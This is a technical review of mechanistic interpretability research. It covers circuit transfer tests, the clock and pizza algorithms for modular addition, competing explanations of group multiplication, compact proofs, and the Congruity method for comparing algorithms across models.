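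They repeated the main analyses on a grammar task, in which the model must continue "The curtains near the scaffold" with "are" rather than "is". This gave another 75 circuits. Across the three bands they could match for word length, circuits did only 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, and the difference was significant in one of the five models. Edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger in this task, and in four of the five models they no longer transferred better than common-word circuits. This supports the explanation that circuit size caused the gap in the copying task.

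Both tasks are simple, and all the pretrained models belong to one family. ACDC keeps or removes an edge for the whole prompt, so the transfer test could miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions.

### Testing whole components or single edges

The result of a transfer test depends on what the analyst leaves intact. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes only two of those connections (edges). *Edge-level evaluation* leaves the two intact and corrupts the other 48. *Source-level evaluation* leaves all 50 intact, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

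Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges found in all five conditions. In the 1.4B model, these shared edges scored 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the 70M model, the gap was 22 points. The gaps are so large partly because the shared edges leave out much of each full circuit. Full circuits in the 1.4B model scored 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points.

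Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If two circuits use the same heads but connect them differently, the test treats them as the same circuit, so they always get the same score. Most circuit studies test whole components in this way. The IOI circuit's 87% score, for example, comes from a test that kept whole heads. Testing whole components is reasonable when an explanation only names the heads that matter, but a claim about how those heads are connected needs an edge-level test.

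### When circuits do not transfer

Other studies have found differences in function. Rai and colleagues changed the form of a task rather than its vocabulary, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI sentences or making active sentences passive. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, and counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the random variation they estimated for the test prompts.

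| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The median overlap was almost the same whether one circuit transferred or both did, so measuring overlap could not have replaced the transfer test. A circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Both circuits transferred in only three of the 21 IOI pairs.

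These results don't contradict those on word frequency, since a model is more likely to change its method when the form of a task changes than when only the words do. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. However, Rai and colleagues' test allows for random variation only in the test prompts, so some of the failures may come from chance variation in the circuit search. Mahale found that circuits obtained with different settings were unrelated in function as well.

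### A procedure for comparing circuits

These studies suggest the following order of work.

1. **Repeat the extraction.** Find several circuits for each condition, using fresh prompts each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. This is expensive, as their 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. Repeats are necessary because an edge's estimated importance varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that averaging over a limited set of prompts and then applying a cut-off turns small variations into different circuits. More stable methods exist. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between repeated runs, though for image classification. But even a perfectly stable method may just pick the same one of several working circuits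 every time.

2. **Keep the edges found in most runs**, for example in two of three. Check that the resulting circuit still performs the task alone. Then compare the overlap between conditions with the overlap between repeated runs for one condition. If the two are about equal, the structure gives no reason to think that the conditions differ.

3. **Test transfer in both directions at edge level.** Divide each score by that of the condition's own circuit, and measure how well repeated circuits for the same condition transfer to one another's prompts. In the copying task, they kept between 99% and 102% of their accuracy.

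4. **Say that the mechanisms differ only if transfer between conditions is clearly worse than transfer between repeats.** Failure in both directions is the best evidence. Failure in one direction may only mean that one circuit is larger and includes most of the other. If both directions succeed, report the smallest difference that the test could have detected, since two mechanisms inside one circuit would also pass.

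## Explanations that conflict at one level and agree at a higher one

Researchers studying the same kind of network sometimes publish different accounts of the algorithm it uses, each supported by successful tests. In two such disputes, the networks were small enough for later researchers to check the rival explanations closely. A more abstract explanation covered both algorithms in one dispute, and a more detailed explanation covered both in the other.

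### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on modular addition (8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial) often represent the numbers as points on a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this. With $n$ numbers on the dial, the number $a$ becomes the vector

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are around the dial. On an ordinary clock, $n$ is 12 and $k$ is 1, so each hour is 30 degrees from the next.

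The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer, adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The logit for each possible answer $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can use a different method, the *pizza* algorithm. It averages the two vectors:

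$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

For a given answer, all the averages lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so each answer has a pair of opposite slices. The angle of the line is half the angle of $a+b$. The network doubles it with absolute values, using the fact that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The logit is approximately

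$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to compute in layers that set negative numbers to zero.

### A prediction that separates them

The two logits differ only by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which shrinks as $a$ and $b$ get further apart on the circle. The table shows three sums that all equal 8 on a 12-hour dial.

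| Sum | Logit for 8, clock | Logit for 8, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their average is zero, and the pizza algorithm gives every hour a logit of 0. The average of 2 and 8 is also zero, so the algorithm gives the same output for 1 + 7, which is 8, and 2 + 8, which is 10. The clock algorithm adds the angles of 1 and 7, which are 30 and 210 degrees, to get 240 degrees, the angle of 8.

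Real networks avoid this error by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Testing the prediction therefore requires an intervention. Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition with 59 numbers. In Model A, all attention weights had the same fixed value, while Model B learned its weights in the usual way. (With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so.)

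With all but one circle removed from its embeddings, Model A got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Model B's accuracy after the same change did not depend on the difference. With three circles kept, Model A scored 91.4% and Model B 100%. These results are good evidence that the two networks work differently.

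The intact networks differ too. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varies among sums whose two inputs have the same difference, relative to its variation over all sums. A low ratio means the difference largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm. The ratio was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

A formula's fit to the logits is a weaker test. With one circle left in Model A, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, but the clock formula still explained 75%, so an analyst who knew only the clock formula might have accepted it.

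The clock and pizza algorithms do not describe every network. When Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and learned attention, networks with more learned attention were more likely to use the clock algorithm, and some seemed to combine the two. By a strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for deeper ones.

### A more abstract algorithm for both

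McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The original theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an hour on the dial, counting 12 as 0, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4, it must be 0, 4 or 8. Only 8 is in both sets. Sets like these are called *cosets*.

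The theorem is no help with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly. Their model of a neuron's input is a sum of two waves:

$$\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k a}{n} + \varphi_1\Big) + \cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k b}{n} + \varphi_2\Big)$$

The *phases* $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most. With 59 numbers and a frequency of 17, adding or subtracting 7 moves to a neighbouring point on the circle, because $17 \times 7$ is one more than $2 \times 59$. A wave that peaks at 0 is therefore almost as high at 7 and 52 and slightly lower at 14 and 45, and these numbers form an approximate coset.

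Each frequency adds most to the logits of a different set of numbers, and the right answer is the one number in all of these sets. A few frequencies are enough to single it out. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, with 59 numbers, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's logit is more than 0.5 above every other, where each frequency adds at most 1 to a logit.

They report three main kinds of evidence, from networks with one to four layers:

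- Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged in a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed waves that depend on $a+b$ directly.
- The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $n$, as it does in the original theorem.
- With 66 numbers, where exact cosets exist, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce them.

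The first result is weak evidence that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. Both use waves on a circle, and any neuron that follows a wave is active on a run of neighbouring points, so it fits the definition of an approximate coset almost automatically. The other two results are better evidence, because a network made of waves could have used many frequencies or had no preference for exact cosets. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings do use many frequencies, about $n/2$. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or layers reduces the number of frequencies so sharply.

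The abstract algorithm leaves out how a network combines $a$ and $b$ within one frequency. It is consistent with both of Zhong and colleagues' models, though it does not imply that Model A will fail on certain sums when only one circle is left. It is enough to explain why the intact networks are accurate, but anyone who plans to prune frequencies from a network also needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

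### Whether the clock occurs in practice

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not use the clock. Five of the seven authors also wrote the earlier paper, so this is not an independent check.

The argument starts from the two-wave model of a neuron. If the two phases are always equal, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend only on $E_a + E_b$, which is twice the pizza's average. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on the positions of $a$ and $b$ separately. Under the theorem's conditions, the angle of $a+b$, which the clock computes, cannot appear at this stage.

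They then examined two of Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one labelled pizza and the other clock. In both networks, at the frequency they examined, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, with either fixed or learned attention, neurons also tended to respond most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together.

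But the two architectures still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them using a distance between distributions that is 0 when the distributions are identical. The distance was only 0.034 for the inputs at which neurons respond most strongly, but 0.775 for another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that this measure mainly detects unequal phases and does not always separate the architectures.

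They also found that some neurons in networks with learned attention contain an extra wave that depends directly on $a+b$, as the clock requires. This wave might account for little of the variation and still affect the answers. If so, Model B could contain the disc even though it did not fail at particular differences. One could test this by keeping only one circle in such a network, removing the extra wave, and checking whether the network starts to get sums wrong for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

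The two sides therefore agree that these networks place numbers on circles and combine evidence from several frequencies, but they disagree about how networks with learned attention combine the two inputs. Models A and B behaved differently when only one circle was left in place, but this did not show that Model B uses only the clock.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

A *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five cards. "Multiplying" two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the network has to output the single reordering with the same result. Modular addition is also a group operation, because turning a dial by 3 hours and then by 4 is the same as turning it by 7.

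Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain these networks with *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each reordering $a$, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings.
2. Its neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
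3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the logit $\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This is largest when $c = ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the clock is a special case. In a network trained on five cards, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the 120 logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the network's loss on new examples by 70%.

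Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup but found that neurons rule out cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that move the card in place 1 to place 5. They found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices, except in the simple case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

A neuron can detect this coset with simple arithmetic. The first reordering moves the card from place 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves a card from some intermediate place to place 5. If the two intermediate places are the same, the combined reordering moves the card from 1 to 5. Each intermediate place has its own number: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron adds the number for the first place and subtracts the number for the second, so the total is zero exactly when the places match. If the neuron is active, the answer is not in the coset. The network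 sets negative totals to zero, so it needs other neurons to detect mismatches that give this one a negative total. There are 25 combinations of a starting and a final place, and knowing which of them occur identifies the reordering.

Across 228 networks trained on five or six cards, more than 99% of neurons showed at least some of this pattern. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share gives logits that correlate with the traces. The correlation that Chughtai and colleagues found therefore fits both explanations.

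### Interventions that did not decide the dispute

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by changing the networks in ways that should either break the cancellation or preserve it, and all the results were as expected. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful exact cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks.

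| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition with 53 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of setting negatives to zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had cited such a reduction as a strange result that cosets explain and representations do not. Since it also occurs where the network cannot be using exact cosets, these tests are weak evidence for the coset explanation. Repeating an intervention where the explanation is known to be false tests whether the intervention's success supports the explanation, much as running an analysis on an untrained network does.

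McCracken and colleagues later conjectured that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets, and a group of 53 numbers has approximate cosets. If the conjecture is right, similar results in the two kinds of network are not surprising. But Stander and colleagues' explanation depends on exact cosets, so the control is still a reason not to treat these interventions as confirming it.

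### An explanation that contains both

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices of a representation can only rearrange a small set of vectors, so that each vector lands where another one was. For five cards, the main example is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from this set. Let $V$ be the set, $u$ and $v$ two vectors in it, and $r$ a fixed vector that all the neurons share. Up to scale, the neurons together contribute the following to the logit of $c$:

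$$-\sum_{u,v \in V} u^{\top}\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v \cdot \max\big(0,\ r^{\top}(u-v)\big)$$

If $c$ is the right answer, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ leaves everything in place and the first part of each term becomes $u^{\top}v$. This product is largest when $u$ and $v$ are the same vector, but the second part is then zero, so the largest penalties disappear. For some representations, including the one in the five-card example, Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the highest score.

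The earlier explanations describe this structure with different details left out:

| Explanation | Description of a neuron's weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Combinations of entries from one representation's matrices | How the neurons multiply the matrices |
| Stander and colleagues | The same value for every member of a coset | Which values the neurons use when the inputs do not cancel |
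| Wu and colleagues | Both of the above, with a pair of vectors for each neuron | Why some networks depart from the pattern |

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the structure they describe if and only if the descriptions by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues are both true of those weights. At the level of single weights, then, the two earlier groups were describing the same thing. They still disagreed about how the neurons work together, which neither explanation fully specified.

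The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The first representation needs a set of only five vectors, so 25 neurons can cover every pair, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared explanations using *compact proofs*, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. It asks how much an explanation helps to prove that a network is accurate. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to have. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. For these networks, the verifier works as follows:

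1. It uses the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others in the idealized network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's logits could change that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible change. The real network must be right on all of these.

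If the idealized lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real answer must be right. If the network could reduce it by 6, the pair does not count, even if the real answer is right.

An explanation is good if the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes little computation. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of five-card reorderings gives its exact accuracy without any explanation, but this is slow. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least 0% takes no computation but is useless. Wu and colleagues' idealized network shortens the proof because the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so the verifier can find it by running the idealized network once.

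They trained 100 networks on five cards:

| Basis for the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Pairs of vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that another 45 did not fit the explanation, because their neurons did not share the vector $r$ or some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the 55 networks that did fit was 91.7%.

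The proofs support Wu and colleagues' explanation over the coset one, which never gave a guarantee above 0%. The coset explanation may still be true, because its verifier had to assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may mean only that the explanation is incomplete or the verifier is poorly written.

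The method also exposed gaps in Wu and colleagues' own explanation. All the networks they examined fitted both earlier descriptions of the weights, but for some networks they could not prove anything about accuracy. Only this failure showed them that they did not understand those networks.

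## Deciding whether two models share an explanation

The comparisons so far all started from at least one written explanation. Sun and Toneva try to find out whether two models use the same algorithm without explaining either one. If this could be done reliably, researchers would know when an explanation of a small model also holds for a large one, and they could study the easier of two tasks that a model handles in the same way.

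### Comparing sets of implementations

An *implementation* of an explanation is any network or circuit that the explanation is true of. Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if they have the same implementations, and call this relation *interpretive equivalence*. They compare whole sets of implementations because, as Méloux and colleagues showed, one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

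For example, "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" has the same implementations as "add $b$ and $a$, then add $c$", but not the same ones as "add $b$ and $c$, then add $a$". A network that computes $a+b$ and $b+c$ and outputs their sum minus $b$ implements both the first and third explanations. But a network that computes only $a+b$ on the way to the answer implements the first and not the third, so those two are not equivalent.

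Few explanations match exactly, so Sun and Toneva also define a distance. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the implementations of explanations $A_1$ and $A_2$ on one architecture, and let $d(F,G)$ measure how much the components' values in $F$ and $G$ differ over the task's inputs. Then

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)=\max\Big(\sup_{F\in I_1}\inf_{G\in I_2}d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in I_2}\inf_{F\in I_1}d(F,G)\Big)$$

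This is how far an implementation of one explanation can be from the nearest implementation of the other. *Interpretive compression* measures how much the implementations of a single explanation can differ:

$$\kappa(A)=\sup_{F,F'\in I}d(F,F')$$

If one explanation's implementations were at points 0 and 1 on a line and the other's were at 1 and 5, the distance between the explanations would be 4 and their compressions would be 1 and 4.

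A full list of weights has zero compression because it has only one implementation, and a single box between input and output has the largest compression possible. Between these extremes, a more abstract explanation usually has more implementations, and they differ more from one another.

### Why the level of abstraction has to be fixed

One might prefer to call two models equivalent if they share an explanation at *some* level. Sun and Toneva prove that any two models with the same outputs would then be equivalent, and they give three constructions:

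- Reduce each model to a single box between input and output. The two boxes are identical.
- Build a third network that runs both models and averages their outputs. If interventions have to match only at the input and output, both models are abstractions of this network.
- Suppose each model has a part that does nothing. All the intermediate values of one model can be packed into the idle part of the other, because a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers. The result is a perfect translation in both directions.

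To avoid this, one has to fix the explanation's variables and limit the allowed alignment maps. In their practical method, Sun and Toneva do this indirectly by choosing which changes to a model leave its explanation intact. For instance, if an analyst decides that changing GPT-2 small's backup heads leaves the explanation intact, the explanation being compared excludes those heads. A report that two models are equivalent should therefore list the parts the analyst changed, because the method doesn't otherwise fix the explanation's level of abstraction.

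### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an explanation, so Sun and Toneva's algorithm, *Congruity*, works with a sample:

1. Make two variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Run the variants on the same inputs and record the activations in their layers.
3. Check whether the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model. If so, add 1 to the count $s$. Then do the same starting from the second model.
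4. Repeat for $n$ rounds, which gives $2n$ comparisons, and return

$$1-\Big|\frac{s}{n}-1\Big|$$

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, a variant will be closer to its own kind about half the time, so $s$ will be close to $n$ and the score close to 1. If a variant is always closer to its own kind, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0. For ten rounds:

| Comparisons won by the model's own variant (of 20) | $s/n$ | Congruity |
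|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0 |

Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the activations of all layers joined together, the distance is

$$d_{\text{repr}}=\max\Big(\min_{A}\|AH_1-H_2\|,\ \min_{B}\|H_1-BH_2\|\Big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices that may rotate or shrink vectors but not lengthen them. Because of this limit, two networks that differ only in the scale of their activations count as different unless the analyst rescales them first.

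One weakness of the score is that it adds the counts from both directions, so an $s$ of 10 could come from 5 and 5 or from 10 and 0. A split of 10 and 0 can arise when one model's variants are nearly identical and the other's are scattered around them in many directions. The score would then be a perfect 1 even though the two sets look nothing alike, so analysts should report both counts.

Second, chance lowers the score. Even if two models had identical sets of variants, $s$ would rarely be exactly 10 in ten rounds, and the average score would be about 0.8. A score of 0.8 from a short run is therefore not evidence of a difference.

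### Testing Congruity on known algorithms

To see whether the score separates algorithms, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They chose the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting its elements. Here are three of the programs, applied to lists of four numbers:

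| Program | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort downwards, add 0, 1, 2, 3 in turn, and check that the results are equal | 4, 4, 4, 4 (yes) | 3, 4, 4, 4 (no) |
| Sort upwards and check that odd and even numbers alternate | 1, 2, 3, 4 (yes) | 1, 2, 3, 3 (no) |
| Replace each number with how many others are smaller, and check that no result repeats | 2, 0, 3, 1 (yes) | 2, 0, 2, 1 (no) |

They wrote the programs in RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction changes each item in a sequence separately, as an MLP block does. The other selects certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. For example, selecting the first two positions of the sequence 10, 20, 30 and averaging their values gives 15. A compiler can turn any RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it.

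Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones contain only the parts that the program needs. Sun and Toneva therefore trained ordinary transformers to imitate compiled ones. They started from random weights and rewarded a network when interventions on it had the same effects as the matching interventions on the compiled transformer. They trained 100 networks for each program, 600 in all, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer. Each network got at least 96% of lists right.

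Networks that ran the same program had high congruity. Networks with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network scored 0.01. The score therefore distinguished individual programs and also showed which were broadly alike. The networks varied so much in size that architecture alone can't explain the scores.

This is good evidence that Congruity works when networks that run the same algorithm have similar intermediate values. But the training method pushed these networks towards similar values. Networks that learn a task from examples alone might run the same algorithm with less similar activations, and Congruity could then wrongly indicate that their explanations differ.

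### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva next compared pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification (IOI). They made ten variants of each model by leaving the heads in its IOI circuit unchanged and replacing the outputs of other heads with the outputs those heads produced on a sentence with the two names swapped. They then measured the distances on 200 sentences.

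Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B does IOI.

Earlier circuit studies had found this similarity within Pythia. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* identified Name Mover, S-Inhibition and copy suppression heads in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Heads of the expected types generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each step of the circuit, and more than 70% at the last step. The models therefore share the main steps, but other heads contribute too, and Pythia-160M lacks the Duplicate Token Heads that other Pythia models have.

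The difference between the families is less clear. It concerns the heads that make a name less likely. Those in GPT-2 small lower the right name, but the copy suppression heads in Pythia lower the repeated one, which helps. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the rest of GPT-2 small's circuit in GPT-2 medium, but the larger model's negative head behaves as in Pythia:

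| Model | Name that these heads lower | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | The right one | Hurts |
| GPT-2 medium | The repeated one | Helps |
| Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | The repeated one | Helps |

This matters in GPT-2 medium because the negative head has a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head. The heads that influence it are mostly different from those that influence the Name Movers. As in Pythia, but unlike in GPT-2 small, only the Name Movers use the S-Inhibition Heads' signal.

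When Sun and Toneva checked their scores, they assumed that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits. They found unexpectedly high congruity between GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, and between GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. They suggest that similar Name Mover Heads might be the reason. The negative heads could help explain the congruity in the first pair but not the second.

The low scores between families may also reflect differences unrelated to IOI. The Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and the GPT-2 models differ from them in both. Congruity compares whole layers, which contain much more than the IOI calculation, so models from one family might score as similar on any task. The experiment included no pair of models from different families that clearly used the same algorithm, and no pair from the same family that clearly used different ones. Without such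 pairs, the scores can't show whether Congruity detected the algorithm or the family.

### Comparing two tasks in one model

Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to look for a simpler task that could help explain next-word prediction. They compared GPT-2's ordinary predictions with its ability to name parts of speech, which they tested with prompts such as "tree:noun, run:verb, quick:adverb, fluffy:". They used activation patching to find the heads that matter for naming parts of speech, and averaged those heads' outputs. They then measured how similar the averaged outputs were to GPT-2's activations as it predicted tokens in 100 sentences from the web.

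Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions, but clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected the higher scores because placing these tokens depends mostly on grammar. The difference was moderate, however, and the 0.48 for all tokens shows that the two tasks look fairly similar even where there is no reason to think they share an algorithm. No intervention checked whether the heads for naming parts of speech help GPT-2 place a full stop.

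Merullo and colleagues did include interventions when they compared two tasks. In the second task, the model must name the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt. GPT-2 medium answered correctly only 49.6% of the time, although it always gave one of the three colours. Of the 32 heads in the circuit for this task, 25 were also in the IOI circuit. The main difference was that the heads that control what the Name Movers ignore in IOI gave a noisy, unhelpful signal in the second task.

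Merullo and colleagues therefore made three of these inhibition heads and the negative head act as they do in IOI. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the Name Movers attended less to the wrong colours. These results are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar activations are, because the explanation of IOI correctly predicted them.

### What the bounds guarantee

Sun and Toneva support their method with bounds that relate the distance between two explanations to the distance between the models' activations. The upper bound is

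$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the compressions of the two explanations, and $\Delta$ limits how much the two models' outputs differ. Each $\delta$ is the error allowed when a linear map predicts a model's output from any of its layers, or a layer from the output. The last term, $\omega$, is the error in recovering the relevant part of the circuit from the activations.

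Two explanations must be close if the models' activations are similar, all the errors are small, and neither explanation is very abstract. The last condition matters most for the explanations people want, because if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are large, the bound allows a large distance even when the activations match perfectly.

The lower bound is meant to show the reverse, that explanations must differ if the activations differ enough:

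$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1,A_2)\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)+1}$$

$\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the activations. However, a lemma in the paper's appendix proves that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is at most $\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$ under the same assumptions. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that a distance can't be negative. This happens because the theory assumes each layer is nearly a linear copy of the output, so models with similar outputs must also have similar layers.

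Suppose both compressions are 0.25, $\omega$ is 0.05, both $\delta$s are 0.2, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.3. The upper bound is then 1.4. If $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ is 1, the lower bound is −0.1. Depending on the activations, the upper bound could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6, so they are less informative about the explanations than the other terms are.

A third bound concerns the comparisons inside Congruity. Let $p$ be the chance that two implementations $F_1$ and $F_1'$ of the first explanation are closer to each other than $F_1$ is to $F_2$, an implementation of the second. Then

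$$p\ge 1-P\big[d_{\text{repr}}(F_1,F_1')>\kappa_1+\varepsilon\big]-P\big[d_{\text{repr}}(F_1,F_2)<d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon\big]$$

Sun and Toneva's argument works if $\kappa_1+\varepsilon$ is no more than $d_{\text{interp}}-\varepsilon$. They allow any positive $\varepsilon$, which cannot be right, because a very large $\varepsilon$ would make $p$ equal to 1 even for two copies of the same explanation, where it should be about a half. With the condition added, the bound guarantees a separation only between explanations that are further apart than any two implementations of the first can be. Very abstract explanations rarely meet this condition.

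The case for Congruity therefore depends on its experiments, which these problems with the bounds don't affect.

### What the method needs

Sun and Toneva point out that congruity only requires the analyst to find individual parts whose removal leaves the behaviour unchanged, which is much easier than finding the smallest circuit. But removing several of these parts together may change the behaviour, as with GPT-2 small's main and backup heads, so the analyst should check that each finished variant still behaves like the original.

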